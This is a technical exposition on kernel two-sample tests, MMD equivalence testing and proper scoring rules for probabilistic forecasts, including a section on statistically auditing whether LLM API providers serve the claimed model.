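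As Gretton and colleagues explain, these thresholds are high because they must hold for the worst possible distribution. For N(0, 1) and 1,000 draws per side, the 95th percentile of MMD_b under the null hypothesis is only about 0.05. A test with that threshold would detect the shift of 0.3 more than 99% of the time. We cannot calculate the percentile without knowing P, but we can estimate it by shuffling the data. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), shuffling is now the usual way to set the threshold.

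The permutation test has four steps:

1. Calculate the estimated distance between the two samples.
2. Pool all n + m draws, shuffle them, and split them at random into groups of n and m.
3. Calculate the distance between these groups, and repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count how many of the 999 distances are at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by 1,000. Reject if the result, the p-value, is at most 0.05.

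If P = Q, the labels "first sample" and "second sample" carry no information, so every way of splitting the pooled draws is equally likely. The original distance is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 distances, so its chance of ranking in the top 50 is at most 5%. This holds for every kernel and every sample size, and Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove it in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*.

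A permutation test cannot reject at the 5% level when the samples are very small, however different they look. Suppose one station records 11, 12 and 13 degrees and another records 17, 18 and 19. There are 20 ways to split six values into two groups of three, and two of them give the largest distance: the original split and the same split with the stations swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. With four equally well separated values per station, it would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

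Repeating the calculation for hundreds of permutations is slow for large samples. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, use a statistic that is approximately normal when P = Q, so the threshold can be read from a normal table. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) also avoids permutations.

### Bandwidth and dimension

A permutation test has the right level with any kernel, but its power depends heavily on the kernel. We can measure the strength of a difference by dividing the expected value of the unbiased estimate by the estimate's standard deviation when both samples come from N(0, 1). For the test to reject at the 5% level, the estimate must be roughly 1.6 to 2 of these standard deviations above zero.

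The table compares N(0, 1) with two alternatives, using 1,000 draws from each distribution and Gaussian kernels of different length-scales, or bandwidths. The first alternative is N(0.3, 1). The second has the density of N(0, 1) multiplied by 1 + cos 5x, which gives it peaks about 1.26 apart.

| Length-scale | Mean shift of 0.3 | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.09 |
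| 10 | 32 | 0.00000003 |

All four kernels are characteristic, but the two widest barely detect the ripple, even though it is farther from N(0, 1) in total variation distance (0.32) than the mean shift is (0.12). With length-scale 1, a test would need more than 20,000 draws from each distribution to have a reasonable chance of detecting the ripple, and with length-scale 10 it would need about 70 billion. The narrowest kernel is poor at detecting the mean shift because few pairs of draws are close enough to count as similar.

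The median heuristic, a common default, sets the length-scale to the median distance between the pooled draws. For draws from N(0, 1), that distance is about 0.95, and a kernel with this length-scale would miss the ripple.

The number of dimensions also affects how easily a test detects a difference. Suppose the outcome has d independent standard normal coordinates, Q shifts only the first by 0.3, and the length-scale is √(2d), close to what the median heuristic gives when d is large. With 1,000 draws from each distribution, the strength of the difference is 26 for d = 1, 9.8 for d = 10, 3.2 for d = 100 and 1.0 for d = 1,000. In the last case the test detects the shift only about a quarter of the time, because the other 999 coordinates add noise to the estimate but no difference. If Q shifts every coordinate by 0.3, the strength grows with d instead, and Gretton and colleagues saw power rise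 with dimension in one of their experiments with normal distributions. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) argues that in high dimensions the differences often lie in a few coordinates, so its test searches for projections of the data that use only a few.

Several methods improve the choice of kernel. An aggregated test, such as the one by Schrab and colleagues, tries several bandwidths and adjusts the thresholds so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. In the example, we could run all four tests at a level of 1.25% each. The estimate would then have to be 2 to 4 standard deviations above zero. The combined test would still detect both alternatives almost every time, because the best kernel for each gives an estimate far above its threshold.

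Another remedy is to learn the kernel. The analyst uses one part of the data to find the kernel with the highest estimated power and the other part for the test. Without this split, the chosen kernel would exaggerate chance differences between the samples, and the test would reject too often. The two remedies can be combined, but Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *DUAL* that kernels learned by maximising the test statistics tend to be nearly identical, so using several adds little. They reward kernels for being different, then keep the ones that perform well individually, because there is a trade-off between variety and individual power.

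In a sequential test, the data arrive one batch at a time, and no split is needed. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) points out that the bandwidth at each step may depend in any way on earlier draws, but not on the next draw.

There are also theoretical reasons not to use the same kernel for all sample sizes. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares two ways to correct a fixed kernel's low sensitivity to high-frequency differences. Narrowing the bandwidth as the sample grows gives more weight to high frequencies. Spectral regularisation keeps the same kernel but magnifies the differences it had shrunk, down to a chosen limit below which they would be mostly noise.

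### No sample can certify exact equality

If a test does not reject, the distributions may be equal, or the test may have lacked power. With 100 draws per side and length-scale 1, a permutation test misses the mean shift of 0.3 roughly half the time, so a failure to reject is not good evidence that the means agree.

Gretton and colleagues show that every test has this problem at a fixed sample size. In their example, Q gives probability 1/n² to each of n² values drawn from a continuous distribution P. The total variation distance between P and Q is 1, but if n draws from Q contain no repeats, they have the same distribution as n draws from P, so no test can tell the difference. The probability of no repeats is about 61% for large n (the paper's figure of 63% is slightly too high), and it approaches 1 as we build Q from more values.

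Could a better procedure certify that Q = P? Suppose a procedure takes n draws from Q, and possibly an exact description of P, and returns either "equal" or "not shown to be equal", with at most a 5% chance of returning "equal" whenever Q ≠ P.

Choose any distribution R other than P and a small share e, and let

Q_e = (1 − e)P + eR.

To draw from Q_e, we can draw from P and then, with probability e, replace the result by a draw from R. For n draws, the chance of at least one replacement is at most ne. If there is none, the sample is exactly the one we drew from P. The probability of any event, including the event that the procedure declares equality, can therefore differ by at most ne between samples from P and samples from Q_e. Since Q_e ≠ P,

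Pr(declares equality when Q = P) ≤ 0.05 + ne.

The left-hand side does not depend on e, and we can make e as small as we like. So the procedure declares equality at most 5% of the time even when equality holds. It does no better than ignoring the data and declaring equality at random 5% of the time.

For n = 1,000 draws and a share e of one in a million, ne is 0.001. More data do not help, because for any n we can choose a smaller e. Choosing when to stop based on the draws so far does not help either, because the argument applies, for every n, to the event that the procedure declares equality within the first n draws. The proof does not use kernels, so it covers every proper score and every other statistic.

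This holds only if Q_e could be the true distribution. If we know that the chance of rain is either 0.3 or 0.7, we can tell which from a few hundred days of observations. Usually we cannot rule out small deviations, so we have to ask whether Q is close to P instead of whether they are exactly equal.

Whether a sample can certify that two distributions are close depends on how distance is measured. For continuous P, no sample can certify that the total variation distance is below one half. If Q gives equal probability to N values drawn from P, its total variation distance from P is 1, but n draws from Q look like draws from P with probability at least 1 − n²/(2N). As N grows, the same reasoning as before gives the same limit of 5%. This problem does not arise for the MMD, because the empirical embedding converges to the true one at a known rate for every distribution.

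Large samples create the opposite problem, because the test can reject equality over a difference too small to matter. With a million draws per side, the MMD test with length-scale 1 will almost certainly reject equality for a mean shift of 0.01 standard deviations. For temperatures with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, that is a shift of 0.03 degrees, which hardly any forecast user would care about.

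### Equivalence tests

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the hypotheses. They fix an equivalence margin θ > 0 and take as the null hypothesis that

MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ.

Rejecting this null hypothesis now supports the claim that the distributions are closer than θ, and the test's level limits the chance of making this claim wrongly. Drug regulators have long used the same logic to decide whether a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. The impossibility proof does not apply here, because MMD(P, Q_e) = e·MMD(P, R) is below θ when e is small, so declaring Q_e equivalent to P is correct.

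Their normal version extends a 2023 test by Chen, Meintanis and Zhu to samples of different sizes. It calculates

(MMD_b² − θ²)/s,

where s is an estimate of the standard deviation of MMD_b², and declares equivalence if the result is below −1.645, the 5th percentile of N(0, 1). If the true distance is exactly θ, the ratio is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the false positive rate approaches 5%. (Two theorems in the paper print the inequality the wrong way round, but the algorithm has it right.)

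The approximation keeps the error term 2Dr and drops r², which is a poor choice when the margin is small. For a margin that corresponds to a mean shift of 0.1, with 100 draws per side and a Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, 2Dr has a standard deviation of about 0.006 and r² has one of about 0.008. Liu and Gandy add that the usual variance estimate can be too low, in which case equivalence is declared too often.

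Their bootstrap version avoids the normal approximation. Let Pₙ and Qₘ be the empirical distributions of the samples. By the triangle inequality,

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, Pₙ) + MMD(Pₙ, Qₘ) + MMD(Qₘ, Q).

The middle term is MMD_b. If the null hypothesis is true, the left-hand side is at least θ, so

θ − MMD_b ≤ MMD(P, Pₙ) + MMD(Qₘ, Q).

The right-hand side is the total sampling error. Let η be its 95th percentile. If the test declares equivalence only when θ − MMD_b exceeds η, that declaration can be wrong only when the sampling error also exceeds η, which happens 5% of the time.

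We do not know η, but we can estimate it by resampling. We draw n values from the first sample with replacement and calculate the MMD between this resample and the original sample. We do the same for the second sample, add the two distances, and repeat the whole procedure many times. The 95th percentile of the sums estimates η. Liu and Gandy prove that, for each fixed pair of distributions, the estimate becomes accurate as the samples grow. Their proof does not give a sample size that is large enough for every pair.

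For two samples of 1,000 draws from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, η is about 0.06. If the margin is 0.13, the MMD for a mean shift of 0.3, the bootstrap version declares equivalence when MMD_b is below about 0.07. The normal version is less strict, with a threshold of about 0.09 when s equals its true value at the margin. An analyst who wants a guarantee for every pair of distributions at this sample size can replace η with a distribution-free bound like that of Gretton and colleagues. This bound is 0.17 for K = 1, so the margin would need to be above 0.17.

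### The experiments and the choice of margin

Liu and Gandy repeated each experiment 100 times at a level of 5%. The first group compared N(0, 1) with N(μ, 1). Most of these runs used the kernel Stein discrepancy, an MMD with a Stein kernel, which needs a sample from only one of the distributions. With the margin set at the discrepancy for μ = 0.3, both the bootstrap and normal versions of the test kept false positives low when the true discrepancy was well above the margin. When it was exactly at the margin, the bootstrap version still kept them low with moderately large samples, but the normal version declared equivalence too often. With 200 draws and margins set at the discrepancies for μ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, this excess was worst for the small margins. The normal version had more power, though, when the distributions were close. Runs with the ordinary MMD showed the same pattern.

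In another experiment, P was the distribution of 784-pixel MNIST images of the handwritten digit 1, and Q replaced a share ε of these with images of the digit 3. The MMD between P and Q is therefore ε times the MMD between the distributions of the two digits. The normal version again produced too many false positives. The bootstrap version kept its false positive rate within the chosen level and almost always declared equivalence when ε was 0.

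A test with a false positive rate of 5% will usually produce between 1 and 10 false positives in 100 repetitions. The experiments can therefore reveal a rate far above 5%, but they cannot distinguish 5% from 7%.

In the runs with the ordinary MMD, the margin came from a rule based on power. The user chooses a distance θ′ that the test should be able to recognise as close, and a power of 1 − β. The margin is then

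θ = θ′ + η₀.₉₅ + η₁₋β,

where the last two terms are percentiles of the total sampling error. If the true distance is at most θ′, then MMD_b is at most θ′ plus the sampling error. The test therefore declares equivalence whenever the sampling error is below η₁₋β, which has probability 1 − β. Liu and Gandy used θ′ = 0 and a target power of 80%. The actual power at P = Q was close to 100%, because the derivation uses the triangle inequality twice and each use gives something away.

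This rule ensures that the test can succeed, but not that the margin is small enough to be useful. For two normal samples and length-scale 1, it gives a margin of about 0.11 with 1,000 draws per sample and 0.34 with 100. A margin of 0.34 is the MMD for a mean shift of nearly 0.8 standard deviations, or more than 2 degrees in the temperature example. An analyst with little data would thus get a large margin and almost certainly conclude that the distributions are equivalent. It seems better to start from the largest difference that would not matter in the application, convert it to an MMD, and use the power rule only to find the necessary sample size. In some fields, such as clinical trials, regulations already set a margin. Liu and Gandy list a more intuitive interpretation of the margin as an open problem.

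Even a sensible margin applies to only one kernel. Two distributions can have an MMD below 0.05 and a total variation distance of 1, so a result within the margin limits only the differences that the kernel weights heavily.

### Do two interfaces serve the same language model?

Many companies offer the same openly available language models through APIs. To save money, a provider may store a model's weights at lower precision (quantization) or substitute a cheaper model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. They applied an MMD test to responses from the API and from a reference copy of the model, using the same prompts for both.

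Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token, the unit of text that a language model produces. The kernel is not characteristic, because its MMD compares the distribution of tokens at each position separately. Suppose one model answers "yes sir" or "no madam" with equal probability, and another answers "yes madam" or "no sir" with equal probability. Each word has the same probability at each position under both models, so the MMD is zero.

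Gao and colleagues chose this kernel because it has more power in small samples. A characteristic alternative counts only pairs of identical responses. If no two of the 2n long responses are identical, its biased estimate is 2/n for any pair of models, so it gives no information about whether the models differ. In simulations with 25 prompts, 50 tokens per response and an average of 10 responses per prompt, the position-by-position kernel had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical signature in the text). Its power was much lower against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

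They then tested 31 interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Because 16-bit weights are common, they flagged an interface only if its output differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The test does not show that the other 20 interfaces were faithful, because it may have lacked power and its kernel cannot detect every difference.

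Later work found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported that its power to detect quantization of smaller models was below 0.2 and usually near 0.05. The paper also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because different serving software changes the output. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers who use a substitute model for only some requests. Its test ranks each response among responses from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely.

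Partial substitution is especially hard to detect with an MMD test. If a provider answers 10% of requests with another model, the MMD is a tenth of its value for full substitution, and the squared MMD is a hundredth.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, add that honest providers differ from one another because they choose their own randomness settings, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. The null hypothesis should therefore be a set of legitimate configurations. When the researchers raised the MMD test's threshold to cover this set, the test had a power of 0.00 to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

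Their own method measures how surprising each response is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical output. It first adjusts a single randomness setting to fit the whole batch, which accounts for most legitimate differences. Then it counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged each of 26 honest interfaces at most 6.9% of the time.

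When responses were long, the audit rarely detected substitution by the previous release of the claimed model, served from its developer's own platform. Its power was at most 0.07, even at 25% substitution. An interface that passes this audit may therefore still be replacing a quarter of its answers. To certify an interface, an auditor would have to reverse the hypotheses, as Liu and Gandy do, and decide in advance how much deviation from the legitimate configurations is acceptable.

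## Choosing among strictly proper scores

The logarithmic score, the CRPS, the energy score with an exponent below 2 and the Gaussian kernel score are all strictly proper on suitable classes of distributions. They penalise errors differently, so they may rank wrong forecasts in different orders. The choice of score matters in practice because real forecasts are nearly always somewhat wrong.

### Densities, surprises and units

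| Score | Needs | Outcome far from the forecast | Multiplying every outcome by c | Weight at frequency u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | a density | depends on the density there, can be infinite | adds log c per component | no fixed weights |
| CRPS | a CDF or samples | grows in proportion to the distance | multiplies the score by c | 1/u² |
| Energy, β = 1, n components | samples | grows in proportion to the distance | multiplies the score by c | 1/‖u‖^(n+1) |
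| Gaussian kernel, length-scale ℓ | samples | levels off | changes the score, unless ℓ is multiplied by c too | exp(−ℓ²‖u‖²/2) |

If a forecast consists only of samples, we can estimate a density from them and use the log score. But Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, warn that such estimates become less efficient in higher dimensions and that the results depend heavily on the method. The other three scores don't require a density estimate.

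The next table shows how the scores treat surprising outcomes when the forecast is N(0, 1).

| Outcome | Log score | CRPS | Gaussian kernel score, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | −0.418 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 4.44 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 9.44 | 0.289 |

Suppose observations follow N(0, 1), and one forecaster reports this distribution while another reports N(0, 4), which has twice the standard deviation. Over 99 days, the first forecaster has an expected lead of 31.5 in total log score. If a faulty instrument then records a 10 on the hundredth day, she loses 36.8 relative to her rival and falls behind. Under the CRPS, her expected lead is 9.1 and the faulty reading reduces it by only 0.6. Under the Gaussian kernel score, her expected lead is 4.7 and the reading reduces it by 0.1. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper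 scoring rules*, nevertheless do not count the CRPS as robust to outliers, and they propose a robust version. If the 10 were a genuine observation, the large log penalty would be useful, because N(0, 1) gives such an outcome almost no probability.

Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds log 1.8, or 0.59, to every log score, so differences between forecasters stay the same. A Gaussian kernel with a length-scale of 1 degree becomes narrower unless we convert the length-scale too. The energy score has a similar problem only when a vector mixes different quantities. If a forecast covers temperature in degrees and air pressure in hectopascals, switching the pressure to pascals multiplies it by 100, and the score then depends almost entirely on pressure. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, up to a constant factor, the energy scores are the only kernel scores for vectors that treat all directions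 and locations alike and are merely rescaled by a change of unit.

The log score has no fixed frequency weights because it is not a kernel score. For small errors, its expected loss is about ½ ∫ (p(x) − q(x))²/q(x) dx. A density error of a given size therefore adds most to the loss where the true density is low.

### A narrow and a wide Gaussian kernel

Suppose noon temperatures are normal with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 3 °C. One forecast is 1.5 °C too warm but has the right standard deviation, and another has the right mean but half the standard deviation. The table gives each forecast's expected loss compared with the true forecast.

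| Forecast | Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1 °C | Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 30 °C | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 16.5, standard deviation 3 | 0.0132 | 0.00121 | 0.21 | 0.125 |
| Mean 15, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.0422 | 0.00002 | 0.14 | 0.807 |

With the narrow kernel, the overconfident forecast loses three times as much as the warm one, but with the wide kernel, the warm forecast loses about 60 times as much as the overconfident one. Both kernels are characteristic, so both scores are strictly proper.

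When ℓ is much larger than the differences between outcomes, the kernel is approximately 1 − (x − y)²/(2ℓ²). The squared MMD is then close to (m_P − m_Q)²/ℓ², where m_P and m_Q are the two means. The score is therefore nearly the squared error of the mean, which ignores the spread. A very narrow kernel gives nearly the quadratic score, which compares the heights of the two densities. The overconfident density is twice as high as the true one at its peak. Anyone using a Gaussian kernel score must therefore decide what size of error matters before choosing ℓ, whereas the CRPS has no length-scale to choose.

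### Does the energy score detect wrong correlations?

A forecast for several places can be right about each place but wrong about how they vary together. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argued that such errors barely change the energy score. For normal distributions with correctly forecast means and variances, they measured the percentage by which a wrong correlation raises the expected score. Treating two perfectly correlated components as independent raises it from 0.798 to 0.857, or by 7.4%. Forecasting a correlation of 0.4 when the true value is 0.8 raises it by less than 2%. In high dimensions, ignoring perfect correlation raises it by just under 15%.

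Pinson and Tastu call these increases upper bounds, but they did not consider forecasts with the wrong sign. For two components with a true correlation of 1, a forecast correlation of −1 raises the expected score by 22%.

Percentage differences are also a problem, because adding 1 to every energy score gives an equivalent score but reduces the 7.4% to 3.3%. A comparison should instead check whether the score difference between two forecasters is large relative to its daily variation. Ziel and Berk therefore repeated the study with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the mean score difference by its standard error. A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

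Ziel and Berk used 512 observations and represented each forecast by 16,384 draws. When the true correlation was 0, the energy score gave a test ratio of about 4 or more for forecast correlations of at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is ideal for normal distributions, did only slightly better, reaching 4 at correlations of 0.4 and −0.4. Ziel and Berk also tried a score of their own that judges dependence separately from the individual components. It gave smaller test ratios than the energy score, although it rose by about 12% when the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, while the energy score rose by only 5%.

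This is good evidence that the energy score can detect wrong correlations, but only with plenty of data. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of days, so an error with a ratio of 4 over 512 days would have a ratio of about 1 over 30 independent days. Real forecasts also contain far fewer draws. Ziel and Berk cite weather studies that used 8, 19 and 51 draws, and they found that even 16,384 might not be enough for the test to reach full power against some errors.

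### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill designed the variogram score to react more strongly to correlations. For a forecast of n components it is

Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)², summed over all i and j,

where the weights wᵢⱼ are not negative and p is often 0.5 or 1. In *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, they found it distinctly better than existing scores at detecting wrong correlations, both in simulations and in wind forecasts for five wind parks in Colorado.

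The variogram score is not strictly proper, because it misses an error that is the same everywhere. It can also miss a wrong correlation if the variances are wrong too. Suppose two towns have independent temperatures with variance 1, but a forecast gives both towns variance 2 and a correlation of 0.5. The temperature difference between the towns is N(0, 2) under both distributions, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2. Both distributions therefore get the same variogram score for every p and every outcome. The energy score with β = 1 distinguishes them, with a divergence of 0.037.

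In Ziel and Berk's tests with normal distributions, the variogram score was generally less powerful than the energy score, though it improved when the true correlation was high. They also tried a harder problem, based on electricity use, in which a peak always occurs in exactly one of three hours. The energy score distinguished the true forecast from every false one, but the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores did not.

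We can combine the two scores by adding them. The divergence of a sum of scores is the sum of their divergences, so adding a variogram score to an energy score gives a strictly proper score, provided the expected scores are finite. Their relative weight determines how strongly the combined score penalizes a wrong correlation.

### Cases with a wide spread

An average CRPS gives more influence to cases that are hard to predict. Bolin and Wallin consider two outcomes with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Suppose that Ann doubles the first standard deviation and gets the second right, while Beth gets the first right and overstates the second by 50%.

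| Forecaster | Total expected loss, CRPS | Log score | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 0.2 and 1 | 0.009 | 0.318 | 0.137 |
| Beth: 0.1 and 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.053 |

Ann makes the larger relative error, but under the CRPS she loses only a third as much as Beth, because the loss from a given relative error is proportional to the standard deviation. Bolin and Wallin point out that if we test a spatial model by predicting each station from the others, isolated stations have the widest forecasts and so dominate the average CRPS. A common remedy is to express the average score as a percentage improvement over a reference forecast, but they note that such "skill scores" are generally improper.

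Their solution is the scaled CRPS. With lower scores better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the spread that the forecaster announced, and the second penalises a wide spread. To see that the score is strictly proper, write e_P for E|X − X′| under the forecast P, and e_Q for the same average under the truth Q. The CRPS divergence is never negative, so the average of |X − Y| for independent draws X from P and Y from Q is at least ½(e_P + e_Q). With r = e_Q/e_P, the expected loss is therefore at least

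½(r − 1 − log r),

which is never negative. If the expected loss is zero, the CRPS divergence must also be zero, and so P = Q.

The proof requires e_P and e_Q to be finite and positive, which excludes point masses, for which the scaled CRPS would divide by zero. Sometimes the larger influence of widely spread cases is desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where a scaled score would give people in small counties more weight than people in large ones.

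### Giving extreme events more weight

Multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome encourages exaggeration (the forecaster's dilemma). Building the weight into the kernel avoids this, because a kernel score is proper for every kernel. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel proposed two ways to do this in 2023, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. One replaces each outcome x with v(x) before applying the kernel, where v is a chosen function. The other multiplies k(x, y) by w(x)w(y), where w is a weight.

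The threshold-weighted CRPS is an example of the first method:

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx.

The documentation for scoringrules shows that if w is 1 above 30 °C and 0 below, the weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS after every value below 30 has been replaced by 30. Suppose the temperature will be either 20 or 32 degrees, and the forecast probability of 32 is p. The score is then 2(1 − p)² if the temperature is 32 and 2p² if it is 20, which is twice the Brier score. If the true chance of 32 degrees is 0.1, reporting 0.1 gives the best expected score.

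However, the forecaster could move the remaining 90% of the probability from 20 degrees to 5 without changing her score. The divergence is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² w(x) dx, so the score is not strictly proper if w is zero on an interval. If we give temperatures below 30 a weight of 0.1 instead of 0, the false forecast's expected score is worse by 0.1 × 15 × 0.9² = 1.2, and the score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. In general, a strictly proper kernel score remains strictly proper under the first method if and only if v maps different outcomes to different values.

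The second method multiplies the vector that represents each outcome x by w(x). The score remains strictly proper with a Gaussian kernel and a bounded weight that is positive everywhere, because the kernel separates all finite signed measures. If two outcomes have weight 0, both map to the zero vector and the score cannot distinguish them.

For other characteristic kernels, even a positive weight can stop the score from being strictly proper. Suppose a kernel represents dry weather by the vector (1, 0), very wet weather by (0, 1) and showers by (1, 1). These points form a triangle, so different forecasts have different embeddings. Halving the weight of showers moves their vector to (½, ½), the midpoint between the other two. A forecast that gives showers probability one then gets the same score as one that gives dry and very wet weather probability one half each.

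The problem of scale also arises for extreme events at different places. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) therefore applies Bolin and Wallin's approach to extremes, with heavy rainfall as an example.

### Scoring a forecast made of samples

Meteorologists often issue a forecast as an ensemble, a set of m simulated outcomes x₁, …, xₘ. The plain formula for its CRPS is

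(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all i and j. This is the exact CRPS of the ensemble's empirical distribution. As an estimate of the score of the distribution that produced the ensemble, it is too high because, like the biased estimator of the squared MMD, it compares each member with itself. The expected excess is E|X − X′|/(2m).

Replacing 2m² with 2m(m − 1) removes the excess, and forecasters call the result the fair CRPS. The same correction works for every kernel score.

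Suppose that outcomes follow N(0, 1). One centre issues 10 independent draws from the true distribution, while another issues 50 from N(0.3, 1).

| Ensemble | Expected plain CRPS | Expected fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 draws from N(0, 1) | 0.621 | 0.564 |
| 50 draws from N(0.3, 1) | 0.601 | 0.589 |

The biased model scores better under the plain formula because its ensemble is larger. The fair formula is the right choice for deciding which model is better, for example before paying for more simulations. If users will receive exactly these ensembles and treat them as the whole forecast, the plain formula measures the quality of what they get.

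The penalty for using few members is small, however. For 50 draws from N(0, 1) the excess is 0.011, less than half the loss from a mean shift of 0.3. This may help explain the criticism, which *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) attributes to Scheuerer and Hamill, that the energy score cannot distinguish a good representation of a distribution from a very sparse one.

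The fair score assumes that the members are independent draws. With two members, it is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. A forecaster who can choose the members by hand would therefore pick −1,000 and 1,000. This strategy fails if she must draw both independently from one distribution, because half the time both would land on the same side of the outcome.

Computing time can also limit the choice. Comparing every pair of an ensemble's m members takes time proportional to m². Waghmare and Ziegel give a much faster formula for the CRPS that uses the sorted members. For the energy score, Ziel and Berk suggest comparing each member with only a few others. Pinson and Tastu needed more than 12 hours on eight processor cores to score a year of hourly wind-power forecasts with 645 components, although each forecast had only 10 members.

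### Training models that only produce samples

Many machine-learning models turn random noise into an outcome. We can draw as many samples from them as we like, but calculating their density may require too much computation or be impossible. Maximum likelihood, which uses the log score, is then impractical. Generative adversarial networks avoid the density by training a second network to distinguish real data from generated data, but training the two networks against each other is unstable.

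A kernel score needs no second network. For each training example, such as this morning's weather and tomorrow's temperature y, training repeats three steps:

1. Feed the input and several independent noise vectors into the model to get samples x₁, …, xₘ.
2. Calculate the fair kernel score of these samples at y.
3. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

One observed outcome per input is enough to fit the model. If the score is strictly proper and the model is flexible enough, the true distribution of the outcome given the input has the lowest expected score.

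In the CRPS, the average distance to y pulls the samples towards the outcome, and the average distance between samples pushes them apart. Suppose the outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the model produces sZ, where Z is standard normal noise and s is learned. Without the second term, the best s is 0, which makes every sample the same. With the fair formula, the best s is 1. With the plain formula, it is 0.38 for two samples per outcome, 0.83 for ten and 0.96 for fifty, so a model trained on it with few samples would be overconfident.

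The shape of the kernel also matters. If the model starts at N(10, 1) and the truth is N(0, 1), moving the model's mean towards 0 lowers the expected CRPS by about 1 for each unit it moves. Under the Gaussian kernel score with length-scale 1, the rate is about 0.0000001, so the model would hardly learn. The property that protects this score from faulty readings makes it nearly useless when the samples are far from the data. A wider kernel helps at the start but is less sensitive to fine detail later.

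Waghmare and Ziegel trace fitting parametric families with kernel scores to a 2005 paper by Gneiting and colleagues, and training neural networks on the MMD to 2015. They list many later uses, including correcting weather forecasts from physical models. Two newer weather models, ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS and Google DeepMind's FGN, are trained to minimise a version of the CRPS.

A loss that sums the CRPS over locations is not strictly proper for the weather map as a whole, because it ignores how locations vary together. A model trained with this loss can still produce realistic maps if its structure links the locations, for example by using the same noise vector for all of them, but the loss does not guarantee this. Adding an energy score for the whole map would make the loss strictly proper, although it might take many samples for the energy score to reveal errors in how locations vary together.

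Waghmare and Ziegel also cite a 2025 paper by De Bortoli and colleagues that uses scoring rules to train diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The usual training minimises a squared error, so the model learns only the average of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. When the image is very noisy, many clean images are possible, and their average is a blur. A strictly proper kernel score is lowest in expectation only when the model samples from the whole distribution of possible clean images.
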